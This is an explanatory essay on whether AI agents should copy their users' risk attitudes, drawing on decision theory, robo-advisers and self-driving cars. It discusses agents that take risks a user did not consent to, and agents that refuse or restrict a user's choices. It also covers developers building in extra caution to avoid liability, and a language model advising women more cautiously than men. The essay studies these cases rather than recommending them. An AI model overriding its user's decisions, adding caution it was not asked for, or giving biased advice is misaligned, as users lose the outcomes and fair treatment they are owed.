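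Even a representative doesn't always have to copy the person's risk attitude. A timid person may hire a lawyer because the lawyer will hold out for a better settlement than she would dare to. Thoma makes the general point that a cautious person might like, or at least tolerate, a more daring person acting for her. A price list shows what she would choose for herself, but an agent needs information about what she wants it to choose on her behalf, which may be different.

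### A reckless bet that pays off

An agent has a more direct reason to defer to a person's risk attitude if the person cares about risk for its own sake. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a fairly cautious client who discovers that her financial adviser made an extremely risky bet with her retirement savings and could have lost everything. The bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than a safer investment would have earned. If she cares about avoiding risk for its own sake, she has still lost something she valued.

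If the client's caution is only a strategy for ending up with enough money, she seems to have lost nothing, since she now has more money. Buchak understands risk attitudes in this way, as ways of pursuing what we value rather than as further things we value. But if the client also dislikes having her savings at risk, she has lost something, because they were at risk for a while. Stefánsson and Richard Bradley hold a view of this kind, on which people value chances as well as outcomes. Clatterbuck and colleagues think that the first interpretation suits the permissive and required views, and that the second suits the deferential view.

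The example is less clear than it looks, because the bet was probably a bad one by anyone's standards. Say that a safe investment would have left her with £104,000, and that the bet paid either £105,000 or nothing. Even a risk-neutral client would refuse it unless the chance of winning were above 99%. We can object to the adviser's conduct because it was foolish, or because it was secret, without objecting to the gap between the adviser's attitude to risk and hers. (Clatterbuck and colleagues separate the question of what she lost from whether the adviser wronged her, which may depend on her consent.)

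Thoma's example of two treatments shows the gap more clearly, because the risky one is reasonable and slightly better on average. Suppose a doctor gives the risky treatment to the cautious patient and she loses no years of life. She got what she wanted if her caution was a means to a longer life, but if she valued the certainty itself, the doctor deprived her of it.

Thoma doubts that the patient's risk attitude, if it is only a strategy, determines which treatment is in her interest. A defender of deference might say that it does, since the agent has to choose before it knows how the gamble will turn out. But if what is good for the patient depends on what she values, and she values only years of life, then either treatment is a reasonable way to pursue her good. Thoma cites Nebel and Buchak's proposal that when reasonable risk attitudes lead to different rankings of two gambles, it is indeterminate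 which gamble is better for the person. An agent that cared only about the patient's good could then pick either treatment.

Real people may have both kinds of caution, and Thoma expects the two to be hard to tell apart in practice. An agent could ask someone whether she would mind learning that it had taken a risk for her that turned out well. If she would, she may care about the risk itself, or she may only be worried about what the agent will do next time.

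### Autonomy, instructions and trust

Respect for someone's autonomy could be a reason to defer to her even if her caution is only a strategy for reaching her goals. People decide how to pursue their goals as well as which goals to have. An agent treats her paternalistically if it takes more risk than she would, without her consent, for her own good.

Nicholas Makins applies deference to medicine, arguing that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes, according to Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients*. Zhou's thesis, *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (2026), defends deference to known risk attitudes and looks at therapeutic uses of AI.

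Thoma replies that some dispositions don't call for this kind of respect. If someone always takes the left of two identical lettuces, a friend who shops for her doesn't wrong her by taking the one on the right. The autonomy argument works only if attitudes to risk matter more than a habit like this. They might be part of a person's character, or a kind of resolution about how much weight to give to the worst that could happen. But a resolution puts pressure on the person who made it, and it isn't obvious that others have to keep it for her.

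The argument is much stronger when the person has told the agent what to do. Thoma notes that someone who becomes a proxy appears to take on an obligation to follow the instructions that come with the role. If a client says her savings must never be at risk, her agent should keep them safe, whether her caution is part of her character or a passing mood.

Answers to lottery questions are not instructions in this sense. Someone who chose between lotteries with prizes such as $2.00 and $3.85 on a price list was not saying how to invest her pension. A designer could turn the fitted function into something closer to an instruction by showing her the decisions it would lead to and asking her to approve them.

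It also matters how much of a decision people mean to hand over. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote five scenarios for each of nine areas of life, and each participant judged one from every area. The main question was how much of the task the participant would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it.

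People were more willing to delegate communication and travel than tasks involving their mental health, physical health or jobs. They wanted to delegate more if they trusted the agent, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less if they worried that automation would make their lives less fulfilling.

Participants who wanted some automation also described how the AI should do the task. Of the answers the researchers could classify, 48% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result, and 66% asked it to help, suggest or work alongside them, so at least 14% asked for both. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often prefer "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. The answers are better evidence that people want to stay involved than that they want the final say, because only 9% explicitly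 kept the right to review, approve or override. Others may have taken that right for granted.

In about 16% of the answers, people asked the AI to adapt to their preferences or situation, and in 17% they stressed accuracy, safety or reliability. So some people describe something like a representative, and others something like a good tool. The survey had no questions about attitudes to risk, so it can't show whether people want an agent to share theirs. But when someone wants to stay involved in a decision, as many do with their health, an agent can do the preparation and leave the risky choice to them.

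Clatterbuck and colleagues also argue that an agent betrays its user's trust when it takes unexpected risks. They compare it to a scheduling app that fails. Someone who relied on the app could feel betrayed by its makers, because they knew that people would rely on it. Immanuel Kant reportedly kept such a regular schedule that people could set their clocks by it, but someone who was late because he changed his routine could hardly feel betrayed, only disappointed.

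This is a reason to make the agent predictable, which doesn't always require giving it her risk attitude. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the developer of a travel assistant could publish how many flights its users miss and how long they wait at airports. Someone could then trust the assistant even if it left less time before a flight than she would. A developer can't easily compile such a record for an agent fitted to a single person, so adopting that person's risk attitude may make the agent harder to trust.

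### Limits on deference

Some people's attitudes to risk are reckless, and a self-driving car shouldn't go 30 miles an hour over the speed limit just because its owner would. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a compromise, "deference with guardrails", in which the agent follows the person's attitude within limits the developer sets.

Limits on the risks an agent will take for its user are easy to defend when the agent is driving, because other people could die. They are more controversial when the user risks only her own money, for example by having an agent spend all of it on lottery tickets. A human adviser can't stop a client from putting all her savings into cryptocurrency, but he can refuse to do it for her. An agent could likewise refuse to carry out a user's choice without substituting a more cautious one she didn't ask for.

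Cautious users can endanger others too. Suppose someone is extremely anxious not to be late. Her car might calculate that speeding gives her the best chance of arriving on time. But her attitude concerns her own gains and losses, so it doesn't show how much danger the car may impose on pedestrians. A defender of elicited utility can restrict the premise to risks the person bears herself. The agent then needs another standard for the many decisions that also put other people at risk.

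Caution can also lead to the outcomes it is meant to prevent. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce an illustration from the broker Charles Schwab of how $10,000 would have grown between 1970 and 2014.

| Portfolio | Share in stocks | Final value | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

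A saver who always invested cautiously would have ended up with less than half of what the aggressive portfolio produced. These figures cover only one period, and someone who had to sell after a 44% fall would have done much worse than the table suggests. Still, a person can be cautious both about losing money this year and about being poor in retirement, and these two kinds of caution can lead to different portfolios. Deferring to her doesn't settle which kind the agent should follow, but in this case the agent can show her the table and ask.

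Developers also have an interest, because they may be held responsible for what an agent does. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare two crashes from 2016. In one, a Tesla in autonomous mode hit a truck, and they assume the person inside had been told to supervise the car. In the other, a Google self-driving car hit a bus while Google was responsible for monitoring the car's performance, and Google accepted some of the blame. On this account, responsibility depends largely on who supervises the agent, so a developer bears more of it when the agent acts without its user's supervision.

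Bovens would let such responsibility affect the choice. He thinks someone who decides for others may legitimately refuse to risk being responsible for a terrible outcome. Thoma replies that if the decision-maker's own distress is what counts, they are no longer choosing purely for the patient's sake. And if the decision-maker may choose the risk attitude, Bovens hasn't explained why it may be more cautious than the patient's but not bolder.

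The worry that a choice serves someone other than the user is especially serious when a company is involved. Batteux and colleagues cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves because they fear legal consequences. If a developer makes an agent cautious to avoid lawsuits, the developer is safer but the user gains less on average. The developer can fairly refuse to sell a product that takes wild gambles, but it should say how cautious the product is so that people can choose another. A designer who controls thousands of agents may have further reasons to depart from each user's risk attitude, since the designer faces all their gambles at once.

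### When the attitude is unknown

Buchak has proposed that when we choose for someone whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume the most risk-averse attitude within reason, and use the person's own attitude once we know it. In an example that Clatterbuck and colleagues quote, a carpool driver discovers that the seat belts in the back don't work. The driver needs every passenger's permission to drive them without seat belts, but doesn't need permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all the passengers would have preferred to take the risk.

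The rule is based on the idea that a bad result needs a better justification than a good one. Suppose an agent gambles for a stranger and she ends up with nothing. Telling her that she might have won £300 seems a poor excuse. If the agent instead takes a sure £100 and she complains that she might have had £300, replying that she might have had nothing seems a better answer.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that she can reasonably complain about the missed chance, because money she never gets is the same kind of good as money she loses. Anyone who assumes that losses matter much more than missed gains is already risk averse, so this justification won't persuade somebody who isn't.

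If the constant relative risk aversion formula holds, between 34% and 60% of Holt and Laury's participants at the original stakes had an r low enough to prefer a 50% chance of £300 to a sure £100. An agent that followed the rule would probably take the £100 for all of them, against their preference. For a risk-neutral person, that is £50 worse than the gamble. But an agent that gambled for everyone would leave someone with an r of 0.68 £66 worse off, because the gamble is worth only £34 to her. The two losses are similar in size, and the rule prevents only the loss from unwanted gambling.

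The rule also depends on how much caution counts as reasonable. If the limit is an r of 0.68, the agent values a 90% chance of £300 at £216 and prefers it to a sure £100. If the limit is 0.95, it values the same gamble at £36 and takes the £100. A designer can't easily defend the lower limit, because 39% of Holt and Laury's participants exceeded it when they chose for real money at 20 times the original stakes.

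Thoma describes a further objection from Hecht, who argues that we may take risks for someone if this gives her a chance of a minimally decent life. Suppose she will be evicted unless she finds £300. If £100 would do nothing for her, the agent should take the gamble even under the most cautious attitude to risk, so it needs to know about her rent, not how cautious she is. Hecht's argument makes a difference when the £100 would help her but not prevent the eviction.

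Buchak has since offered another defence, which treats a choice for someone as a distribution among the people she might become, with special concern for the worst off. Thoma points out that this reasoning doesn't depend on whether we know the person's risk attitude. It seems to support caution even for a patient known to be bold, contrary to the part of the rule that requires deferring to known attitudes.

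Buchak also uses the rule to argue that society should give extra weight to the interests of the worse off. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) objects that Buchak's approach recommends some choices that go against everyone's preferences, and others that guarantee a worse distribution. In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) finds the argument's assumptions untenable. These objections concern choices for a whole society, so they don't count against using the rule for one person.

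The larger difficulty for an agent with one user is that it will usually know something about her risk attitude, but not know it exactly. It may have a few dozen choices that suggest an r between 0.2 and 0.6. If it assumes the most cautious reasonable attitude, as though it knew nothing about her, it ignores those choices. But it shouldn't treat its best estimate as certain either, given how much estimates vary between methods. People with an r in this range differ on whether they would prefer £100 or a 50% chance of £300, so the agent should ask her about that choice if it can.

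## From small stakes to large, and from one decision to many

Analysts usually elicit a utility function one choice at a time, using imaginary prizes or prizes of a few pounds. The agent that uses the function may manage a pension, make the same small choice every day, or run as thousands of copies. The person's measured attitude is right for the agent's decisions only if it remains right when the stakes are larger and when there are many decisions instead of one.

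### What a small refusal implies about a large one

Suppose someone would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was. If she maximizes the expected utility of her total wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, even a billion dollars. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) gives this example and proves a general theorem of this kind. The theorem assumes only that she prefers more money to less and that each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

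To refuse such a good small bet everywhere, she must value extra money less and less at a very fast rate. Say that her last $100 of wealth is worth 100 units of utility to her. Because she refuses the bet, the next $110 can be worth at most 100 units. Now imagine that she already has that $110. The last $100 of it is worth at most 10/11 of the 100 units, or about 91, because later dollars are worth no more than earlier ones. She would refuse the bet at this level of wealth too, so the following $110 is worth at most 91 units. The $110 after that is worth at most 83. However much she wins, the total can't exceed

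100 + 91 + 83 + 75 + … = 1,100 units

Similar reasoning works downwards, where each $200 of wealth is worth at least 10% more than the $200 above it. Losing $1,000 therefore costs her at least

200 + 220 + 242 + 266 + 293 = 1,221 units

and no prize can make up for that.

Similar results follow even if she doesn't refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Rabin considers someone who is never risk seeking and who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever she has less than $350,000. He assumes nothing else about her attitude to risk. When she has $340,000, she must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

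An agent's designer runs into this problem when deciding what the x in the utility formula stands for. Suppose the person who finds a sure £93 as good as a 50% chance of £300 has £20,000 in savings. The designer could apply the formula to the prize alone or to her savings plus the prize.

| How the designer applies the formula | Value of a 50% chance of £300 | Value of a 50% chance of £300,000 |
|---|---|---|
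| To the prize, with r = 0.41 | £93 | £93,000 |
| To her total savings, with r = 0.41 | £150 | about £114,000 |
| To her total savings, with r = 113 | £93 | £124 |

In the second row, the agent is almost risk neutral about small sums and ignores her answer. In the third, the designer has raised r until the formula reproduces her answer, and the agent would refuse an even chance of losing £125 however much she could win. The first row avoids both problems, but the agent would turn down a sure £90,000 in favour of a coin toss for £300,000 because of an answer she gave about £93. Holt and Laury's participants became more cautious as the real stakes rose, so she might well object to that choice.

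### Gains, losses and everything else she owns

Economists have several replies to Rabin. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports one by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that the absurd results come from applying utility to wealth and don't arise if people apply it to income. On this view, her refusal at every level of wealth is a single fact about a small range of gains and losses, so we can infer little from it about how she would treat large ones.

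A drawback is that the agent needs a starting point for measuring gains and losses. If her account rises from £20,000 to £25,000 and then falls to £22,000, she may have gained £2,000 or lost £3,000. Like Anthony and Betty, who both end up with the same $2 million, she may want different things depending on which starting point she has in mind. An agent that resets the starting point every evening could also treat her differently from one that resets it every year, even though her money and prospects are the same.

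Rabin favours loss aversion as the explanation. Suppose losses count 2.25 times as much as gains, and value is otherwise proportional to the amount of money. She then refuses to risk £100 for £110, but she would risk £1,000 for anything over £2,250. These answers are sensible at both scales. But her caution about small bets then comes from loss aversion, which the agent might have reason to correct and which a curve over wealth can't represent.

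Rabin adds that people tend to consider each risky choice by itself. He cites Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler, who argue that investors judge their gains and losses about once a year even when they are saving for much longer. Shares often fall over a year, so these investors demand a higher return for holding them than their plans require. An agent can judge gains and losses over the longer period, but then it is no longer choosing as the person would.

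Considering a gamble together with the rest of an uncertain future can make even someone with Beth's attitude much more willing to take it. In *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, Stefánsson uses the same risk function, R(p) = p², to evaluate an even chance of losing 1 unit of wellbeing or gaining 2. By itself, the gamble has a value of −0.25, so she should refuse it. He then adds it to an uncertain future that could bring anywhere from −5 to 205 units, with an average of 100. That future has a risk-weighted value of 62.03 without the gamble and 62.27 with it, so now she should accept. The gamble hardly changes how bad the worst results could be, but its average gain is as large as before.

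So separating value from attitude to risk doesn't remove the problem of scale. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (2008) argues that reasoning like Rabin's also applies to other theories of choice. Whichever theory the designer uses, somebody has to decide which of the person's other risks the agent should count, and her answer about a single £300 gamble can't settle that for decisions about her pension.

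### A hundred bets instead of one

The economist Paul Samuelson once offered some colleagues an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. One of them refused, saying that he would feel the loss more than the gain, but added, "I'll take you on if you promise to let me make 100 such bets." A hundred bets would win him $5,000 on average, and his chance of losing money overall would be about 1 in 2,300.

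In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson argued that the colleague was inconsistent. If the colleague would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth he could reach during the series, he would want to refuse the hundredth bet, whatever had happened in the first 99. A series of 100 bets is therefore worse for him than a series of 99, which is worse than a series of 98, and so on down to no bets at all.

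The proof is valid for anyone who maximizes the expected utility of wealth, but its starting assumption is very strong. Rabin points out that someone who met it would also turn down an even chance of losing $200 or winning $20,000. Samuelson noted in a final footnote that a long series might be acceptable if the colleague would take single bets when richer. According to Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Ross (1999) showed in *Adding Risks* that people who maximize expected utility will accept a long enough series of independent, favourable bets unless their dread of losses grows exponentially with the size of the loss. Most cautious people can therefore refuse a single bet and accept a long series, as the colleague did, without contradicting themselves.

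An agent that acts for one person every day is in the colleague's position. Suppose it faces the choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300 a hundred times, and the person's r is 0.41. If the agent applies her utility function to each choice separately, it values each gamble at £93, so it takes the sure £100 every time and collects £10,000. If it applies the same function to the total, it values the hundred gambles together at about £14,970, so it accepts them all. The same elicited r therefore leads to opposite policies, which differ in value by almost £5,000.

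The best policy for her depends on how she uses the money. If it goes into savings that she won't touch for years, she has little reason to care about any single result. If she needs £100 each week for food, she can't buy it in the weeks when she gets nothing, even if her average over two years is good. The price list used to estimate her r didn't cover either situation.

People like Beth may also want the whole series of bets and still refuse each one as it comes. With Beth's risk function, one or two of Stefánsson's gambles are unacceptable but three together are worth taking. If she decides on them one at a time, she can reason that she will refuse the last one, so she should refuse the one before it, and so on back to the first. Stefánsson notes that she needs some way to bind herself to the plan. Software can provide one if she approves a policy in advance and the agent keeps to it.

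Philosophers disagree about how much this reasoning establishes. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) argues that if people are guided by their attitudes to whole courses of action, Buchak's theory recommends almost the same choices as expected utility theory. In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson (2021) replies that such arguments don't refute theories that allow for risk aversion.

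Repetition also helps only when losses add up rather than multiply. *Long-run arguments for maximizing expected utility* describes a bet in which heads returns three times the stake and tails returns nothing. A risk-neutral agent that stakes everything each time will have, on average, almost 58 times the original sum after ten rounds, but it has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of ending with nothing. An agent in charge of someone's savings can benefit from repetition only if no single loss stops it from making the later bets.

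### Acting for the user or for everyone

Software adds another kind of repetition, because a designer sets how every copy behaves. This raises what Thoma calls the moral proxy problem, the question of whom an artificial agent acts for. A self-driving car could be a proxy for its owner, making the decision a driver used to make, or for the designers and regulators, who decide at once how thousands of cars will behave.

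Her automated rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Saving the one may be reasonable in a single rescue, but a designer may have to set the policy for 100 such choices with independent results. The cautious policy saves 100 people. The risky policy saves 150 on average, and it saves fewer than 100 only if it succeeds at most 33 times, which has a probability of about 0.04%. (The calculation is the same for Samuelson's colleague, who loses money if he wins at most 33 of his 100 bets.) The cautious policy now looks unreasonable, since it will almost certainly save fewer people.

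In Thoma's second case, a self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills the two people in another car. Changing lanes kills fewer people on average, 0.002 compared with 0.003, but Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out two deaths.

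Over 100,000 such encounters, staying kills 300 people on average and changing lanes kills 200. The chance that staying kills fewer than 250 is about 0.14%, and the chance that changing lanes kills more than 250 is about 0.7%. If we ran the two policies on separate sets of 100,000 encounters, staying, the cautious policy, would kill fewer people only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

Someone who stays in the lane must also have a more unusual attitude than the cautious rescuer does. Under expected utility theory, she has to count two deaths as more than three times as bad as one. If Beth applied her risk function to numbers of deaths, she would save the one person at the rescue centre but change lanes in the car. A designer can't assume that a user who is cautious in one of these cases will be cautious in the other.

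The number of repetitions needed also depends on how much better the risky option is. If the chance of saving three people is only 34%, the risky policy saves 102 people on average over 100 rescues, but it has about a 46% chance of saving fewer than the 100 that the safe policy would save. That chance falls to 1% only after about 27,000 rescues. A designer with a few hundred cases could still reasonably be cautious.

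Thoma concludes that a proxy for the user may need to be risk averse, while a proxy for the designer should be risk neutral, at least when the designer controls enough similar choices. The designer can't avoid this conflict by treating the agent as a proxy for both, because the two roles call for different instructions. The designer also can't tell cautious users that everyone would gain from a common rule, as they do from rules that prevent traffic jams, because each car's risks here are independent of the others'. A uniform policy would change what a user's car does without making her own situation any safer.

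Both answers have drawbacks. Letting users set the level of caution respects reasonable disagreement about risk, and it leaves the choice to the people who may have to live with the memory of what their car did. But if the designer builds cautious cars for them, more people will almost certainly die than under a risk-neutral policy. Under that policy, however, a company or government makes decisions that individuals used to make, and a rescue centre will often save nobody when it could have saved someone. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to blame users for such results, since they would not have made that choice themselves.

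### When every copy makes the same mistake

The 0.04% figure assumes that the rescues succeed or fail independently. Zhao points out that if one coin toss decided all hundred bets, the colleague would have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000, which is the original bet at a hundred times the stakes. Similarly, if one event decided all 100 rescues, the risky policy would have an even chance of saving 300 people or nobody.

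This can also happen when copies of an agent share a way of estimating the odds, even without sharing a coin toss. Suppose every rescue centre runs the same model, and the designers are 80% sure that it works as intended. If it does, the risky option succeeds 57.5% of the time. If it has a flaw that affects every copy, the option succeeds only 20% of the time. The overall chance of success is still 50%, and the risky policy still saves 150 people on average in 100 rescues. But the chance that it saves fewer than 100 is now about 20%, the same as the chance of a flaw.

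Over a million rescues, the differences between individual accidents average out but the flaw remains, so the policy still has a 20% chance of doing worse than the cautious one. Testing the model on similar data may not reveal the flaw if the test cases have the same gap as the training data.

A risk-neutral designer would still choose the risky policy, since the average hasn't changed. But the designer can no longer persuade everyone else by arguing that the policy is almost certain to do better. Whether a cautious designer should switch depends on how closely the errors are linked. If we apply Beth's risk function to the total number of lives, the policy with the possible flaw is worth about 132 lives, more than the certain 100. If a single event decides every rescue, the policy is worth only 75.

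The designer can reduce the danger by starting small and checking the results. Suppose the centres try the risky policy on 20 rescues and stop if it saves fewer than 20 people, the number the cautious policy would have saved. This rule stops a flawed model about 91% of the time and a sound one only about 1% of the time. The rule works here because the results are quick and easy to count. An error that affects pensions might take decades to show, and a single trading error repeated by thousands of copies could do damage before anyone stopped them.

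Stopping also takes someone willing to do it. Stefánsson gives the example of Sweden, which opened its schools to private providers in the 1990s. Most experts now seem to think the change did harm, but the providers it enriched have lobbied to keep it. A company that profits from an agent could have similar reasons to leave a bad policy in place.

### Who bears the losses

A risk-neutral policy may benefit some people at the expense of others. Each time the rescue centre takes the gamble, it abandons someone the team would certainly have saved. Over 100 rescues, 100 such people die so that about 150 others can live.

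Still, potential victims have a good reason to accept the risky policy in advance. Suppose someone knows that she will be one of the four people involved, but not which one. The cautious policy gives her a 25% chance of being saved, and the risky policy gives her 37.5%. Since she either lives or dies, even an extremely cautious person would want the higher chance. The preference for the cautious policy comes from whoever sends the team and dreads saving nobody.

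Money is different because one user's gamble is no safer when other users gamble too. Suppose an agent has 100 users, each with a choice between a sure £100 and a 50% chance of £300. The designer sees an average total of £15,000 if they all gamble and a certain £10,000 if they all take the sure £100. But if they gamble, about half will get nothing, and a user with an r of 0.41 would rather have had the £100.

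Samuelson pointed out that an insurance company makes its owners safer by dividing the risks among more owners. Insuring more ships alone doesn't make them safer, since it also increases what they could lose. If the 100 users agreed to share their winnings equally, each would receive £150 on average, and the chance of receiving less than £100 would be 0.04%. Almost any of them would accept that. Without such an agreement, the designer's confidence about the total doesn't justify overriding a cautious user's attitude to her own money.

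The case for accepting a policy in advance also weakens when people know which side of it they will be on. In Thoma's example, changing lanes moves the danger from pedestrians to people in other cars, but it also lowers the largest risk any one person faces, from 0.3% to 0.1%, so a motorist would find it hard to complain. With other numbers, a policy could reduce total deaths by repeatedly endangering the same small group. Thoma notes that when harm to one of two people is unavoidable, expected utility theory rates always choosing the same person and tossing a coin as equally good, although the coin seems fairer. A designer who compares only average totals would miss this difference in fairness, however many cases the average covered.

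## What a wrong utility function costs, and how an agent can allow for error

No estimate of a person's attitude to risk is exact, so the case for elicited utility depends on the remaining error being small enough to tolerate. When an agent chooses between two fixed options, an error may make no difference. Someone with an r of 0.41 prefers a sure £100 to a 50% chance of £300, and an agent that puts her r at 0.6 will also take the £100. If it puts her r at 0.30, it takes the gamble, which is worth £7 less to her. An agent that manages her savings can choose from a continuous range of risk levels, so almost every error leaves her worse off.

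### Too bold and too cautious

Suppose an agent divides a person's savings between stocks and a safe account. Write m for the average yearly return on stocks above the safe rate, s for the standard deviation of that return, and w for the proportion of her savings in stocks. On average she earns wm more than the safe account would pay, and the standard deviation of her return is ws. A common formula for what this is worth to her is

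value = wm − ½ × g × (ws)²

Here g is her coefficient of relative risk aversion, applied to her savings as a whole. The value is the sure extra return that she would find as good as the investment. It is highest when

w = m / (g × s²)

With m at 5%, s at 18% and g at 3, she should have 51% of her savings in stocks. The investment is then worth as much to her as a guaranteed 1.29% a year, or £257 on savings of £20,000. The table shows what she gets if the agent uses a different g.

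| g that the agent uses | Savings in stocks | Yearly value to someone whose g is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 103% | £0 |
| 2 | 77% | £193 |
| 3 | 51% | £257 |
| 4 | 39% | £241 |
| 6 | 26% | £193 |
| 12 | 13% | £113 |

If an agent uses half her true g, it puts twice the best amount in stocks and she loses the whole gain from investing. If it uses double her g, it invests half the best amount and she loses a quarter of the gain. The average gain grows in proportion to the money in stocks, but the penalty for risk grows with the square of that amount, so holding k times the best amount gives her 2k − k² of the possible gain. Above twice the best amount, she would be better off with no stocks at all.

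The asymmetry comes from how g is converted into a portfolio. Halving g adds 51 percentage points of stocks, while doubling it removes only 26. Portfolio errors of equal size lose her the same amount. If the agent sets g at 2, it holds 26 points too much in stocks and she loses £64, the same as if it held 26 points too little. An agent therefore has reason to lean towards caution if its estimate of g could be out by the same factor in either direction. It doesn't have this reason if she names a percentage of stocks herself and is as likely to go too high as too low.

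The asymmetry can also disappear or reverse. Many automated advisers don't borrow to invest, so they never hold more than 100% in stocks. Someone whose g is 1.5 wants to hold about 100%. An agent that puts her g at 0.5 does her no harm because of this limit, but one that puts it at 3 loses her a quarter of the gain.

Errors about the market can matter as much as errors about the person, because doubling m has the same effect on the portfolio as halving g. If stocks return only 2.5% more than the safe account, an agent that knows her g is 3 but expects 5% will hold twice the right amount of stock, and she again gains nothing from investing.

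The formula also needs a g that describes her attitude to her savings. Any g below 1.54 leads to a portfolio of 100% stocks or more. About 83% of Holt and Laury's participants had an r below 0.68 at the original stakes, so an agent that used the r from their lottery answers as g would invest everything they had in stocks.

Suppose the alternative to an elicited estimate is a default that puts 60% of everyone's savings in stocks. For someone whose g is 3, the default costs only £7 a year compared with the best portfolio, and an elicited estimate does better only if it falls between about 2.6 and 3.6. For someone whose g is 6, the default costs £228 a year, and any estimate above 2.6 does better. Elicitation can therefore help most when a person's g is far from the value that suits the default.

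A test that scores an agent by its own utility function can't detect that the function is wrong. Dixon (2026), in *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, calls this danger utility-specification risk. Dixon tested a portfolio agent on market data from 2024 to 2026 with a risk aversion equivalent to a g of 7, chosen to give about the same volatility as institutional balanced portfolios. The agent beat five other strategies by that measure. But the reported returns imply that anyone with a g below about 4 would have been better off splitting their money equally among the nine available assets.

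### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Companies have sold automated investment advice, or robo-advice, to the public since the financial crisis of 2008. *Personalized Robo-Advising* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Zariphopoulou, 2019) reports that robo-advisers managed more than $600 billion in the United States in 2019. Most assess clients through online questionnaires and choose portfolios by weighing average return against variance, as in the calculation above.

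*Robo-advising* (Alsabah, Capponi and colleagues, 2019) describes how two of the largest firms did this at the time. Wealthfront asked clients how they would react to a large fall in the market, and whether they cared more about making gains or avoiding losses, or cared about both equally. It combined the answers with facts such as the years until retirement to produce a risk score. Betterment used clients' age, income, goals and time horizon, but not their tolerance for risk.

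Such questionnaires have some of the same problems as laboratory methods. Alsabah and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which Kenneth Yook and Robert Everett gave the same investors six standard questionnaires and found low correlations between the results. They also report that Singapore's financial regulator proposed in 2017 that robo-advisers should resolve inconsistent answers by asking further questions or contacting the client. That would catch contradictions within one questionnaire but wouldn't reveal that a different questionnaire would have given the client a different portfolio.

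Even a perfect measure of g would not be enough to make a suitable recommendation. *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) explains that a recommendation must also reflect a client's age, income, time horizon and need for cash. The formula for w includes none of these, so if two clients both have a g of 3, it puts 51% of each client's savings in stocks, even if one of them needs the money for a house next spring.

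### Learning from portfolios and scores

Alsabah and colleagues propose an adviser that learns from a client's own portfolio choices. When she picks a percentage of stocks, the adviser can run the formula for w backwards to find the risk aversion her choice implies. In each of three kinds of market, it asks her to choose five times, averages the results and then invests without asking again. In simulations, within two years it performed almost as well as an adviser that knew the client's risk aversion from the start. It also did better than clients who chose for themselves, even when choosing took them no time, because averaging removed some of their mistakes.

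Five choices are far too few to find a client's exact risk aversion. In the simulation, risk aversion ranged from 2.2 to 8.3 in steps of 0.1 (on a scale where each number is half of g), and the value implied by a single choice could be off by as much as 3. With errors that large, finding the right step with 90% confidence would take more than 3,000 choices in one kind of market. But a portfolio close to the best one is nearly as good. For a client in the middle of the range, a typical error after five choices reduces the gain from investing by only 2% or 3%.

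This is some of the best support for the premise that the remaining error is tolerable, but it depends on the simulated clients being right on average. If a real client always chose more boldly than she would on reflection, the adviser would learn the wrong value, and seeing more of her choices would only make it more confident in that value.

Wang and Wong (2026), in *PreFER*, propose an adviser that shows the client one investment at a time, for example as a list of possible gains and losses with their probabilities, instead of asking her to construct a portfolio. She scores how well the investment suits her, and the adviser updates its estimate of her risk aversion and suggests another. Wang and Wong prove that if she makes no errors and also says whether each suggestion is too cautious or too bold, her scores reveal her risk aversion exactly. If she does make errors, the adviser still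 becomes increasingly likely to suggest something she accepts.

The proof that an adviser can recover an investor's utility function exactly assumes that the adviser already knows its general shape. If she accepts any portfolio above a certain score, the adviser can stop at one that is some way from her best. She also judges each investment on the adviser's own forecast of the market, so her approval doesn't protect her if the forecast is too optimistic.

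### Language models as advisers

About half of adults in the United States and Britain now report using language models for financial guidance, according to surveys cited in *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had 1,000 Americans write prompts asking for advice on spending and investing, then simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for life. Most would move closer to what economic theory recommends, with larger emergency savings and more money in diversified funds.

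But the advice also depended on who had written the prompt. Prompts written by men led to about 5% higher average wealth at 60 than prompts written by women, partly because the model recommended more stocks in response to the men's prompts. When the researchers added "I am a man" or a similar label to prompts that didn't mention gender, the label accounted for about a third of the gap in recommended stock funds. A cautious person may reasonably accept lower wealth, but a woman who writes the same words as a man, and so reveals the same attitude to risk, shouldn't get a more cautious portfolio because of an average difference between the sexes.

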